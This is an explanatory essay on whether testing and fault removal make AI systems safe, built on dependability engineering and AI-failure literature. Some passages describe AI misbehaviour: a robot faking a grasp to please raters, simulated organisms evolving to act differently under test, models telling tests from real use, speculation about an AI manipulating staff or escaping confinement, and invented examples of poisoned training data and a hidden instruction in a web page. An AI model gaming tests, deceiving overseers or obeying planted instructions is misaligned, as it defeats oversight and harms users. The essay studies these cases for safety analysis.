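# Are software testing and bug removal enough to make AI systems safe?

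## What testing, fault removal and safety mean

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and comparing the results with what the program should have produced. When a result is wrong, engineers look for the cause, fix it and test again. Much of the dependability of everyday programs, from payroll systems to aircraft controls, comes from this routine. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) use the same routine before releasing a model. Whether it is enough to make an AI system safe is a separate question, because a program can do what its makers built it to do and still put people in danger.

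Phone navigation apps are an everyday example. In December 2017 a wildfire shut the 405 freeway in Los Angeles, and apps such as Waze and Google Maps sent some drivers looking for a way round into neighbourhoods that were burning and under evacuation orders, according to KPCC's *LAPD warns navigation apps sent drivers into Skirball Fire zone* (2017). Such apps favour roads with little traffic, as Mashable's *LAPD says navigation apps steered people to neighborhoods on fire* (2017) explained, and streets next to a fire have little traffic. KPCC suggested as a possible cause that the apps had received no data on the borders of the evacuation zone, so an empty road in the path of the flames could have ranked as a good route.

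If that account is right, the route-finding worked. A test of whether the program returns the fastest road marked as open would have passed. Carrier Management (2017) reported that Waze responded by changing the map, marking about 150 road segments as closed, but still had trouble keeping up with the fire.

### Specification, test, verification, validation

Much of engineers' settled vocabulary for cases like this comes from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). The paper defines a system's function as what its makers intend it to do, and the functional specification as the description of that function. For example, a navigation app's functional specification might require it to take a start, a destination and current traffic, and return the route with the shortest expected travel time over roads that the map marks as open.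 A specification can also cover dependability by stating how frequent and how severe failures may be, for which classes of faults and in what environment.

*Chapter 4* of SWEBOK, a guide to the accepted knowledge of the software profession, defines testing as running a program to check for expected behaviour on a finite set of cases, which testers select from a usually infinite domain of possible inputs. The main difficulty is that these cases usually can't cover every possible input. The later *SWEBOK Guide V4.0* distinguishes unit tests of single pieces, integration tests of how the pieces interact, system tests of the whole, and acceptance tests, which end users generally run or help to run. After every change, engineers also do regression testing, which means repeating earlier tests to make sure the change has broken nothing. At every level, a person or program has to decide whether an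 output is right, which engineers call the oracle problem. This is easy when the program sorts a list but hard when it gives a medical opinion.

Verification means checking that a system meets its specification. Testing is one way to do this. Other ways don't involve running the program. Colleagues can read through the code, analysis tools can search it for known kinds of mistake, or mathematicians can prove that it has a given property.

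Validation means checking the specification itself. In 1984, the computer scientist Barry Boehm described verification as asking "am I building the product right?" and validation as asking "am I building the right product?" (quoted in GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates software in medical devices, similarly defines validation in its *General Principles of Software Validation* as confirming, with objective evidence, that the specifications conform to users' needs and intended uses. The FDA also treats a written requirements specification as the baseline for both verification and validation, so without one there is nothing firm to check against. For the navigation app, verification means comparing its routes with the rule about fast, open roads. During validation, someone should have questioned whether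 that rule serves drivers in a city on fire.

### From fault to failure

"Bug" is the everyday word for a fault in software, but people also use it loosely for the cause of a problem, the wrong state inside the machine or the bad result. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish the three. A fault is the judged or supposed cause of an error. An error is the part of a system's state that may lead to a failure. A failure is an event in which the system's service departs from correct service.

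Suppose a programmer makes a mistake in the app's rule for timed road closures, so that the program treats a road that closes at six o'clock as open until seven. That mistake is the fault, and it lies dormant until ten past six, when a driver requests a route and the faulty line runs. The program now holds a wrong value for that road, which is the error. The error has no effect unless the route uses the road, in which case the driver arrives at a barrier and the app has failed. The failure of one component also counts as a fault in the larger system that depends on it.

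A test can expose a fault only by activating it. Avižienis and colleagues observe that most remaining faults in large, complex programs are hard to activate on purpose because they depend on rare combinations of internal state and outside requests.

They measure failure against the system's function, and the written description of that function may be wrong. A system can therefore comply with its specification and still fail, in which case the fault lies in the specification. People may recognise such a failure only afterwards, from its consequences, and they may disagree about it. They could disagree about the Los Angeles routes, for example. Anyone who thinks the apps' function included keeping drivers out of fires will find a specification fault. Someone who thinks the function was to find quick routes over the roads reported as open will look instead at the supply of data. According to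 KPCC, the city's closure notices passed through several checks before they reached Waze, and the city's transport department did not work with Google Maps at all. Specification faults are only one class of fault among many, but no amount of testing against the faulty specification will reveal them.

### Reliability, safety and the four means

Avižienis and colleagues define reliability as continuity of correct service, which engineers usually express as a failure rate. They define safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for the users and the environment. A failure counts as catastrophic when its harm exceeds the benefit of correct service by orders of magnitude, or beyond any comparison. Unlike reliability, which depends on how often a system fails, safety depends on the consequences of its failures.

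An unreliable system can still be safe. A railway signal that turns red whenever its circuit is in doubt may delay trains every week, but it is safe with respect to collisions. Engineers call a system fail-safe when its failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor. A program with a very low failure rate can also be unsafe, if it serves millions of people correctly for each person it gravely harms. People disagree about whether a system that always worked correctly would therefore be safe. Avižienis and colleagues insist that all these properties are matters of degree, because faults are unavoidable and no system is ever totally reliable or totally safe.

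They group the methods for reaching dependability under four heads:

- **Fault prevention** keeps faults from getting in, for example through design rules or programming languages that rule out certain mistakes.
- **Fault tolerance** avoids failures although faults are present, for example by computing a result through several separate channels and comparing the answers.
- **Fault removal** reduces the number and severity of faults. Engineers verify the system, diagnose what went wrong, correct it and verify again. The work continues after release as maintenance.
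- **Fault forecasting** estimates how many faults remain, how often they will show themselves and with what consequences.

Testing followed by bug fixing is fault removal, one of the four means. Tests can also be used for forecasting if their inputs are representative of the operational profile, the distribution of inputs the system receives in real use. Avižienis and colleagues argue that removal alone is not enough, because engineers do not find every fault and a repair may introduce a new one. The specification that engineers check against is also likely to contain faults, "as does any system". The researchers conclude that the best way to make a system dependable is to use all four means together, preferably at each step of design and implementation.

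The paper also groups the means by purpose. Prevention and tolerance give a system the ability to deliver service that people can trust, while removal and forecasting give people grounds for confidence that it has that ability. The FDA similarly tells manufacturers to concentrate on preventing defects and not to try to "test quality into" code already written. The grounds for confidence were also incomplete in 2004, when Avižienis and colleagues listed safety with respect to accidental development faults among the properties that practitioners regarded as impossible to evaluate, or as yielding no significant result, because there was no accepted basis in probability theory.

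### How developers make a language model

These terms all come from work on programs that people write line by line. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is built differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of the process.

The core of the system is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing nodes joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, expressed as a number called a weight. Developers first collect an immense body of examples, much of it from the internet, and filter out duplicates and some harmful material. During pre-training, the network receives a stretch of text and predicts what follows. When the prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the next one a little better. Developers repeat this over billions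 or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but is not yet much use as an assistant.

Post-training shapes how the model behaves. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the training process rewards some of the model's outputs and penalises others. The rewards may reflect what human raters prefer or, in mathematics and programming, whether a checker finds the answer correct. Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the results meet their specifications, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. This is the stage that most resembles a software engineer's cycle of testing and repair.

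Developers then turn the model into a product. In the report's example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other components. Developers may add filters that block harmful inputs or outputs, and scaffolding, which is software that lets a model use tools, keep notes and carry out a task over many steps. Most also put standing instructions, written in ordinary language, before the user's text. After release, they gather feedback and keep updating the system, often through further training.

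The finished system is therefore a mixture, and its parts differ in how far an engineer can read and repair them.

| Part | What it consists of | How developers change it |
|---|---|---|
| Training program | Code that engineers wrote | Edit the code and train again |
| Weights | Numbers that the training process set | Usually by further training |
| Interface, tools and scaffolding | Code that engineers wrote | Edit the code |
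| Filters | Code, often with a smaller trained model inside | Edit the code or retrain the filter |
| Standing instructions | Text in ordinary language | Rewrite the text; its effect depends on the weights |

The older vocabulary of testing and fault removal applies when the cause of a failure is in the code. If a filter skips every message longer than a certain length, somebody can find the line responsible, correct it and run the tests again. Nobody wrote a model's weights, however, and no line among them corresponds to a rule such as "refuse requests for poisons". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that the strategies a model learns in training "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers". Researchers have made some progress. VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* describes techniques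 for mapping the pathways inside a model that lead to a particular response. But Anthropic also wrote that it did not understand how models do most of the things they do.

Developers of a language model can skip diagnosis, the step between finding a failure and correcting it. They can see a bad answer and train against it without locating its cause, so they may have removed the fault or only changed the conditions under which it appears. It is also difficult to specify what the model should do. A checker can determine whether arithmetic is right, but no document lists the right reply to everything a person might type into a chatbot, and for many requests reasonable people would disagree about what the right reply is.

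### The evidence on whether testing is enough

Conceptual argument can establish whether working correctly and being safe are the same thing. One sound counterexample is enough to refute a general claim, but it does not show how common such cases are. Estimating that requires classifications and counts of faults, which show how many arise in code, where repair is straightforward, and how many arise in specifications, data or training. These counts include only the faults that somebody found and recorded.

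If tests resemble real use, the number a system passes can be used to calculate an upper limit on its likely failure rate. That condition is a weak point for AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which test results before release do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk afterwards, and notes that models now more often distinguish tests from real use. A mathematical proof can cover every input without sampling, but it establishes only the property that someone has specified, and only if its assumptions hold.

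Accident investigators work backwards from the harm, so they can find causes that nobody thought to test for, even when every component met its specification. Their investigations are poor evidence of how often accidents happen, because people do not investigate systems that run without incident. The most direct evidence on repair comes from experiments in which researchers train a model to stop a known unwanted behaviour and then look for what remains. The value of this evidence depends largely on how closely the behaviour studied resembles one that arises by accident.

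Developers' release records document what companies tested, what they found and what they released anyway. The companies write these records themselves and have incentives to keep important information private. Safety standards set out what older industries came to require of dangerous machinery besides testing. They reflect engineers' considered judgement, often formed after accidents, but those engineers mostly had in mind software that someone could read.

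## Does working as intended amount to safety?

After the Los Angeles fire, an engineer could answer that the apps' makers had simply left something out. If the specification had told the app to keep drivers out of evacuation zones, the dangerous routes would have counted as bugs and testers could have caught them. Put generally, this is the best argument that testing and bug removal are enough:

1. Engineers write the safety requirements into the specification.
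2. Every unsafe act by the system then departs from the specification, so a fault must have caused it.
3. Engineers find and remove all the faults.
4. The system no longer acts unsafely, so it is safe.

Defenders of the argument can concede that nobody finds all the faults in practice and still say that each repair brings the system closer to safety. Engineers also do write safety requirements. According to Avižienis and colleagues, a specification may call for safeguards against particular dangerous conditions. But the meaning of "fault" changes partway through the argument.

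### Two readings of "fault"

Suppose that a fault is anything that makes a system depart from its written specification. Engineers can then look for faults by comparing what the program does with what the specification requires. But removing every fault makes the system safe only if the specification rules out every dangerous act. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, cites a demanding definition of completeness, under which requirements must be sufficient to distinguish the desired program from any undesired program that somebody might design. It is hard to imagine a specification that meets this standard for a navigation app, let alone for a chatbot.

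Safety requirements can also conflict. Leveson gives the example of automatic train doors, which must stay shut unless the train has stopped at a platform but must also open anywhere in an emergency. Somebody has to decide what counts as an emergency and who may declare one. If they decide badly, the doors can trap passengers while working exactly as specified, so making the software match its specification doesn't fix the mistake.

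A fault could instead be defined as anything in the program or its specification that leads to harm. A system without faults would then be safe by definition, but engineers would no longer have a document to compare it with. They would need to know what leads to harm before the harm occurs, and the definition doesn't help them find out.

Avižienis and colleagues use the word in a similarly broad sense, which includes specification faults. They also include bad decisions that developers make on purpose, for example to save money or make a system easier to use. Often nobody recognises such a decision as a fault until the system has behaved unacceptably.

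So the argument relies on both meanings of "fault". Testing removes faults in the narrow sense, but a system is safe only if it has no faults in the broad sense.

Engineers could try to close the gap over time by adding a requirement after every accident. Leveson calls this approach "fly-fix-fly" and thinks that engineers must put more effort into preventing the first accident, because a single loss can now be enormous. Hazard analysis looks for harm in advance by starting from the losses engineers want to avoid and working back to the conditions that could produce them. But it is a way of working out what the specification should contain, so anyone who relies on it has already accepted that testing and repair are not enough on their own.

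### Reliable systems that are unsafe, and the reverse

Leveson argues against the belief that a system is safe if its parts don't fail. Like Avižienis and colleagues, she distinguishes reliability from safety, but she defines reliability strictly as continuing to meet requirements.

A chemical plant can be reliable but unsafe. It may make its product on schedule for years while releasing toxic material into the surrounding area. Its mission is to make chemicals, and not harming people nearby is a constraint on how it does so. Measuring how well the plant fulfils its mission doesn't show whether it meets that constraint.

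Human operators, by contrast, can be unreliable and still make a system safer. An operator who ignores the prescribed procedure is unreliable by definition, but the procedure may be dangerous in circumstances its writers didn't foresee. Leveson reports many cases in which operators prevented an accident by departing from procedure. She concludes that "high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety".

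She points out that, under her definition, a system cannot fail where nobody has stated or assumed a requirement, because any behaviour is acceptable there. Much of what a chatbot might write falls under no written requirement, so in those areas it cannot be unreliable in the strict sense, although it can still do harm.

Leveson also makes the stronger claim that making software more reliable will have little impact on safety. In a column for Communications of the ACM, she writes that she has seen hundreds of software-related accidents in 40 years, and that none came from wrongly implementing requirements that were correct, complete and safe. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because it is one expert's recollection, not a published count. More importantly, after almost any accident somebody can name a requirement that would have prevented it, so the meaning of "complete" can be stretched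 to fit every case, much as "fault" was in the argument above.

A reliability engineer with over 35 years of experience, writing for Accendo Reliability, accepts that a reliable operation can be unsafe and an unreliable one safe. But in his experience, reliable operations are safer than unreliable ones. Leveson's examples fit his view, but her stronger claim contradicts it.

The column adds that safety depends on the surroundings. A reliable gun is safe when fired in an empty desert but very dangerous when fired in a crowded shopping mall. Some engineers apply this point to AI. Jeffrey Snover, a fellow at the Berkman Klein Center, argues that the phrase "AI safety" wrongly treats the technology as a whole system when it is a component of one (Berkman Klein Center, 2026). In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) similarly want assurance to focus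 on the safe use of AI.

### Intended by whom?

"Working as intended" is ambiguous too. It can mean doing what somebody wrote down, doing what the developer wanted, or doing what serves the people the system affects. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) meet the same difficulty in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* when they try to define what it means for an AI product to work. A product might work if it lives up to the seller's claims, but the seller may have chosen a specification that doesn't solve the problem. It might work if it is fit for its intended use, but some intended uses are impossible. It might work if it meets the expectations of everyone with a stake in it, but they consider this test too broad because it includes wider ethical questions as well as performance.

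One of their cases shows how much the meanings can differ. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Northern California used Rekognition, Amazon's face-recognition product, at its default setting to compare members of the US Congress with a database of police mugshots. The software wrongly matched 28 members. Amazon replied that police should set the confidence threshold at 95% or 99%. But Raji and colleagues found that Amazon's own blog posts and sales campaigns had used 80% or 85%, and the advice to raise the threshold was in manuals that users did not read. At least one police client said it hadn't known it needed to change the default.

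The program reported matches above 80% confidence, as its default setting required, so a tester who checked it against that setting would have found no bug. But Amazon said police should use a different setting, and the people in the photographs did not choose either one.

Validation can narrow the gap between what developers write and what they want. That would have helped with the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight software acted as designed on a false sensor reading before two fatal crashes. It helps less when the developer or client wants something that harms other people. In 2015 the UK's Home Office wanted to find foreign students who had cheated in English tests, and the testing company ETS used voice recognition to identify them. ETS classed 97% of all UK tests as suspicious and 58% as invalid, and the Home Office began cancelling the visas of people with an "invalid" result. Experts' estimates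 of the error rate ran from 1% to 30%. The head of the National Audit Office said that officials should have worked just as vigorously to protect students who had not cheated. Software testing can't settle how many innocent students the government may accuse in order to catch a cheat, because that depends on whose interests count.

### The case for ordinary engineering

Bug removal still matters. Raji and colleagues argue that scholars and policymakers worry about powerful AI doing the wrong thing while overlooking AI that doesn't work. They selected 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 from a database of more than 800 incidents and controversies. In each case, the failure of a product said to use AI or data caused the reported harm. They sorted the causes of failure into four groups: impossible tasks, engineering failures, failures after deployment, and false or misleading claims about what a product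 can do.

The harms are serious. Michigan's MIDAS system falsely flagged more than 20,000 cases as unemployment-benefit fraud, and one man it accused had to file for bankruptcy before the state cleared him two years later. Idaho used a formula to set limits on assistance for people with developmental disabilities. According to the ACLU of Idaho's legal director, its builders threw out two-thirds of their records because of data-entry errors and entries that made no sense, then built the formula on what was left. Basic data checks, which require no theory of machine intelligence, should have stopped that project.

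The collection can't show what share of AI harm comes from malfunction, because Raji and colleagues picked only cases of malfunction. It also suggests that repair isn't always possible. They argue that engineering can't make a program read criminality from a face, because appearance has no plausible connection with crime. Users could silence a Nest smoke and carbon monoxide alarm, recalled in 2014, with a wave, but the company found that other movements could silence it too. A better sensor would not have been enough, because no sensor detects waves perfectly. The alarm also needed a failsafe against accidental silencing, which its designers had not provided.

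Raji and colleagues go further and call fears of losing control of an AI "extremely premature", arguing that a system must work before it can work too well. They were writing in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, about the systems of the time. Their reasoning also has a gap, because a competent system can still malfunction by achieving something other than what its developer wanted.

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2018), in *AI & Global Governance*, gives the fullest statement of the engineering view. She treats AI as a set of software development techniques. She argues that companies should record what code they write, when, why and by whom, along with the data and software libraries they use. They should test before release, monitor the system in use, and pay for the damage it does unless they can prove they took due care. She holds up driverless cars as an example to follow, writing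 that after every fatality up to then, the world knew within a week what the car had perceived and why it had acted as it did.

Bryson (2017) argues that AI can be audited even though nobody can read a neural network, since auditors of a company's accounts don't examine the accountants' neurons either. The abstract of Bryson (2025), in *AI, Corporate Responsibility, and Democratic Legitimacy*, extends the point to human institutions, which function adequately although no one person understands them in every detail. Auditors can examine the process instead. In a talk covered by InfoQ's *Accountability is the Goal for AI, with EU Regulations Supporting Transparency* (2026), Bryson said that they check whether the company followed best practice, what it tested, and how it knew that the product was ready. She also said that a company that can't tell whether a product's outputs are acceptable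 shouldn't deliver it, and that the law should favour the simplest AI that does the job.

This is a theory of accountability, and Bryson doesn't claim that testing guarantees safety. In a comment on whether scientists can prevent bad outcomes from AI, Bryson says that engineers can build safe systems but sometimes make mistakes, and that nobody can promise otherwise. Unlike testing alone, liability gives companies a reason to look for hazards that no specification mentions. But it works through courts and compensation, so it suits harms that someone can trace and a company can pay for. A process audit can show that a company ran its tests without showing that the tests covered the danger.

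### Where AI departs from ordinary software

Bryson's critics say that experience with ordinary programs misleads people about AI. People have learned that bugs can do great damage and that programmers can fix them, so they expect programmers to patch a misbehaving chatbot in the same way. The critics draw five contrasts between AI and ordinary software, most of which make ordinary software seem better than it is.

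Bad behaviour in AI comes mostly from the training data rather than from mistakes in the code, and no one can read all the data behind a large model. But ordinary software also goes wrong for reasons outside the code that its programmers wrote. Avižienis and colleagues mention wrong configuration settings and bought-in components with unknown flaws.

Programmers can sometimes find a bug by reading the code. But Leveson thinks it quite easy to build software whose behaviour nobody can work out for all conditions, and her column cites an estimate of 10⁴⁰ possible states for one system that prevents aircraft collisions. The difference between ordinary software and AI models is clearer after a failure. Programmers can often follow an ordinary program step by step to the point where it went wrong, whereas developers usually can't trace a model's bad answer to particular training examples.

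**Retraining a model gives less assurance than fixing a bug.** A programmer who corrects a faulty line of code knows why the failure should stop, though repairs can break other things, which is why regression tests exist. After retraining a model to remove a behaviour, developers know only how it responds to the prompts they tried, and someone may find another prompt that brings the behaviour back.

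Programs that do several things at once don't always give the same output for the same input. A language model in principle would under fixed conditions, but developers usually add some randomness. Small changes to the input matter more than this randomness. Raji and colleagues note that misspellings or trivial changes of format can produce unexpected results, so testing one wording is poor evidence of how the model will respond to another.

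**AI developers have less control over what they build than engineers of ordinary software do.** They can aim for a generally better model, but they can't specify in advance everything it will be able to do, and users sometimes discover abilities after release that the developer didn't know about. Engineers can build ordinary software to a specification, although this is the most idealised part of the comparison. According to Avižienis and colleagues, the United States wasted $1.5 billion on an air traffic control system that failed in development, and faulty specifications are among the main causes of such failures.

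Even after these corrections, a repair to a trained model proves less than a repair to ordinary software, because engineers often can't tell whether they have removed the fault. This weakens the step in the argument where engineers remove all the faults. It weakens Bryson's proposals on records and liability less, because they don't depend on reading the model's weights.

### Testing a finished AI

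The contrasts do cast doubt on another of Bryson's claims. She wrote in 2018 that people can know how likely an AI system is to perform its assigned task, "and only that task". In *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* (2023), written for the research group AI Impacts, Rick Korzekwa denies that anyone can yet know this about an advanced AI. He criticises policies that treat AI like a car or an appliance, which a company builds, evaluates, and then either releases or sends back for more work.

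He first objects that a system's behaviour in a test does not reliably predict its behaviour in use. In one experiment, human raters trained a simulated robot to grasp an object. It learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping. This satisfied the raters, whose approval was the nearest thing to a specification.

In another case, the researcher Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms in an evolution simulation from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, he measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent. Rates held steady for a while and then began to climb. The organisms had evolved to recognise the inputs of the test environment and to stop copying themselves there. This happened without any intention on their part, because Ofria's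 test removed only the fast copiers it could detect.

These are small experiments and anecdotes, and they don't show how often large commercial models do anything similar. But they show that when developers use test results to decide what to keep, a system can pass the test without having the property they want. An ordinary program changes in response to its tests only when a programmer changes it.

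Korzekwa's other objection is that the argument for bug removal describes a system whose faults are gone, but engineers have to run the system to find them. While a faulty brake line harms nobody in the workshop, he argues that an advanced AI might exploit a weakness in its computers or manipulate the people working on it, and so cause harm before anyone has approved its release.

Korzekwa allows that product-safety rules may be useful alongside other measures, especially early on. Bryson asks for more than a test at the end. She has written that companies can use extremely complex AI if they provide enough documentation, live testing and "ring fencing", meaning limits on what the system can reach. They disagree about whether such limits will hold. Bryson treats them as part of good engineering practice, while Korzekwa expects that it will be difficult to confine an advanced AI and very difficult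 to notice when it is trying to get out.

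## How faults are classified and where they arise

Whether bug removal can make an AI system safe depends partly on where its faults come from. If most are coding errors, testing and repair should remove a large share of them. Testing is much less likely to catch a poor decision about what to build or a mistake someone makes after testing ends.

Engineers often sort faults by the phase of a system's life in which they arise. For example, a travel agency might commission an AI assistant to answer customers' emails and issue refunds. If the managers who write the requirements forget to ask for an identity check before each refund, that is a specification fault, and it exists before anyone has written code. If a programmer then confuses euros with dollars in the refund code, that is a development fault. If an administrator connects the assistant to the wrong bank account after release, that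 is an operational fault.

Testers who compare the finished assistant with its requirements should find the currency mistake. They have no reason to report the missing identity check, because the requirements don't include one. They also can't find the connection to the wrong account, because it doesn't exist yet.

### Eight questions about a fault

Avižienis and colleagues worked out a much finer classification in their 2004 paper. They look at each fault from eight viewpoints, which amount to eight questions with two possible answers each:

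- Did it arise during development or during use?
- Is it inside the system or outside it?
- Did nature cause it, or did people?
- Does it affect hardware or software?
- Did somebody mean to do harm?
- Did it come from a deliberate decision or from a slip?
- Was it an accident, or did somebody lack the competence for the job?
- Is it permanent or temporary?

Eight questions with two possible answers each give 256 combinations, but many of them make no sense. For example, the questions about malice, deliberation and competence apply only to human actions, not to a power surge from lightning. Avižienis and colleagues judge 31 combinations to be likely and allow that others may turn up later.

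A deliberate fault is not always malicious, because people can make bad decisions with good intentions. The classification includes competence because some very harmful mistakes come from people or whole organisations that were not competent to do the work. When people have died or lost money, a board of inquiry or a court may have to decide whether those responsible were competent.

The 31 combinations fall into three groups. Development faults arise while people are building the system, physical faults affect hardware, and interaction faults reach the system from outside while it is in use. The groups overlap. A manufacturing defect in a chip is both a physical fault and a development fault, and a fault caused by cosmic rays disturbing a computer in orbit is both a physical fault and an interaction fault.

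An interaction fault usually does harm only if the system already has a vulnerability, meaning an internal fault that lets the external fault affect the system. If a thief empties the agency's refund account by sending the assistant a cleverly worded email, the email is the external fault and the assistant's tendency to follow it is the vulnerability. Developers can test for the vulnerability before release, even though they can't yet know about the email.

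Avižienis and colleagues count maintenance as development, even though it happens after release, because it covers every modification of a system in use, including new features as well as repairs. Changing a system can therefore introduce the same kinds of faults as building it.

A configuration fault, such as a badly chosen security or network parameter, counts as an operational fault from outside the system, even if somebody makes it during an upgrade. Administrators are part of the environment in which the system is used, as are users and intruders, and choosing a setting is a way of interacting with the finished product. Developers may test the product thoroughly without ever trying the settings that a particular customer runs.

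### Lists made for other purposes

*Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (Scott and Yampolskiy, 2019) reproduces a simpler list that the computer scientist Peter Neumann drew up in 1994. The list has ten sources of computer-related problems: requirements, system design, hardware implementation, software implementation, honest mistakes in use, wilful misuse, equipment malfunction, natural causes, faulty analysis, and changes late in a system's life such as upgrades and decommissioning. Program bugs come under only one of the ten. The list is easy to use, but some headings describe when a problem arose and others describe who caused it. Sabotage by a designer could therefore go under system design or wilful misuse, whereas the eight questions record the phase and whether there was malice separately.

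Scott and Yampolskiy found Neumann's list too broad for their purpose, because it included hardware, and not detailed enough on software. They also classify something different. Avižienis and colleagues sort faults, which are causes, while Scott and Yampolskiy sort failures, which are events, along four dimensions:

- **Consequences** may be physical, mental, emotional, financial, social or cultural, and may fall on individuals, companies or communities.
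- **Agency** may be accidental, negligent, intentional or malicious. A failure is negligent if nobody foresaw it but somebody could have.
- **Preventability** runs from trivially preventable to unpreventable.
- **Life-cycle stage** may be concept, design, development, testing, operation or decommissioning.

The concept stage is a useful addition because it covers systems that nobody should have built. Scott and Yampolskiy place China's automated censorship of references to the Tiananmen Square massacre at this stage. They accept that the software has exactly the effect its owners intend, which means a tester would find no bug in it, but they call it a failure because many western observers would consider the effect harmful.

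The labels are a less reliable guide to where a fault came from. The stage is supposed to show when the problem entered the system, but Scott and Yampolskiy assign a typing error in a computer game's code to the testing stage. Somebody must have made the error while writing the code, so the label here seems to mark when a tester should have caught it. Scott and Yampolskiy also acknowledge that their judgements of agency and preventability are partly subjective.

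Some researchers exclude ordinary bugs when they classify AI failures. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, list 16 AI failures between 1959 and 2016 and include only "failures of intended intelligence". They argue that a robot or a program can kill someone for reasons unrelated to its intelligence. They also exclude hacking and repeat occurrences.

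The remaining faults can be divided into mistakes during learning and mistakes during performance. During learning, a system may pick up something that merely correlates with what its designers wanted. In a frequently cited example, a vision system meant to recognise tanks learned to distinguish the backgrounds of the photographs instead.

This is a reasonable way to study what is new about AI. But it can't show how much harm from AI products ordinary debugging could prevent, because it leaves out the cases that debugging suits best. A customer whose bank details leak suffers just as much whether the cause is a bug in the code around the model or the model itself giving them away.

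The boundary is also hard to keep. The list includes a factory robot that grabbed and killed a man in 2015, although the paper sets aside accidents with industrial robots. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker concede that, on the most extreme interpretation, any program with an "if statement" is a simple AI and all its bugs are AI failures. Scott and Yampolskiy later use a broader scope that includes software close enough to AI to be instructive.

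Yampolskiy and Spellchecker also see an exponential trend in the list. Ten of the 16 entries date from 2015 and 2016, but that could reflect wider use of AI and more press coverage as well as worsening behaviour. In *Predicting future AI failures from historic examples*, Yampolskiy (2018) more fairly describes the collection as a first attempt at a public data set of AI failures.

### Six faults in one assistant

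The travel agency's assistant is a convenient way to try out the 2004 classification on AI. All six faults in the table are invented.

| Fault | Class | Could testing find it before release? |
|---|---|---|
| **Badly chosen reward.** Training rewards the assistant for closing cases quickly, so it learns to put off customers with difficult complaints. | Development; human-made; not malicious; deliberate, since somebody chose the reward | Only if testers measure something else, such as whether customers got the refunds they were owed |
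| **Mislabelled data.** Clerks marked some non-refundable fares as refundable in the training examples. | Development; human-made; a slip | Yes, if somebody checked the test answers separately; no, if they contain the same mistake |
| **Serving-code bug.** The code that passes messages to the model mixes up two customers when traffic is heavy. | Development; human-made; a slip | Usually, if testers simulate heavy traffic; rare timing problems may escape |
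| **Wrong permission setting.** An administrator allows refunds of any size when the agency meant to set a limit of €100. | Interaction; human-made; a slip | No, if the administrator chooses the setting later; a check at installation could find it |
| **Poisoned training data.** A fraudster plants web pages that teach the model to recommend a fake booking site when a certain phrase appears. | Development; human-made; malicious | Unlikely, unless testers happen to use the phrase or somebody inspects the data |
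| **Hostile instruction in a web page.** A hotel's page contains hidden text telling the assistant to send it the customer's details. | Interaction; human-made; malicious | Not the page itself, which may not exist yet; tests can find the weakness, but only for the kinds of attack that testers try |

Ordinary testing works best on the serving-code bug because the bug exists before release, a programmer can find and correct the line that causes it, and everyone agrees that the assistant should not mix up its customers.

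Whether testing finds faults in the reward or the labels depends on how testers decide which answers are right. Suppose the agency sets aside a tenth of the clerks' examples to test the assistant. If the clerks made the same mistake throughout, an assistant that has learned it will still score well. To catch the mistake, somebody has to check the answers against the airlines' fare rules, which costs more than reusing examples the agency already has. Similarly, if the developers rewarded the assistant for closing cases quickly, a high score for speed doesn't show whether speed was the right thing to reward.

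Developers can prepare for faults that arise later, such as the permission setting and the hostile page. They can't test a future administrator's choices, but they can test whether the assistant accepts a dangerous setting without a warning or follows instructions it finds in a document, and they can limit the damage if it does. A refund limit in the payment system would cap the losses from several of these faults, even if nobody had found them. In the terms of Avižienis and colleagues, such a limit is closer to fault tolerance than to fault removal.

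### Where the classification strains

The classes in the table are not always distinct. Mislabelled data is a development fault, but it is hard to say whether the fault lies in the specification or the implementation. A clerk who marks a non-refundable fare as refundable has implemented the agency's written rules incorrectly. But the labels also define the correct answers for training, so a model that reproduces the clerk's mistake has learned what they specify.

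Poisoned data is also hard to classify. Avižienis and colleagues describe the development environment as the physical world, the developers, their tools, and the production and testing facilities. They allow for malicious developers, but a stranger who plants text on a public website, hoping a company will train a model on it, is not a developer and may have no contact with the company. The fault arises during development but comes from people the agency can't vet.

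Retraining after release is harder to classify. It modifies the system, so under the rule for maintenance it counts as development. But suppose the assistant learns every night from the day's conversations, and some customers teach it to insult others. Their messages are interaction faults, because those customers belong to the environment of use, but the changed weights also fit the definition of a development fault, because a development process produced them.

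Microsoft released its chatbot Tay to learn from Twitter users, and within hours it began posting racist tweets. Scott and Yampolskiy assigned this failure to the concept and design stages. The classification matters because it suggests a remedy. Someone who blames the users will want to block abusive ones, someone who blames maintenance will want to test every update, and someone who blames the concept will not let a chatbot learn from strangers at all.

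Nightly training also means that testers can't finish their work before a single release. They would have to repeat it every morning, and they couldn't test only the subjects of the previous day's conversations, because further training can change a model's answers on other subjects too.

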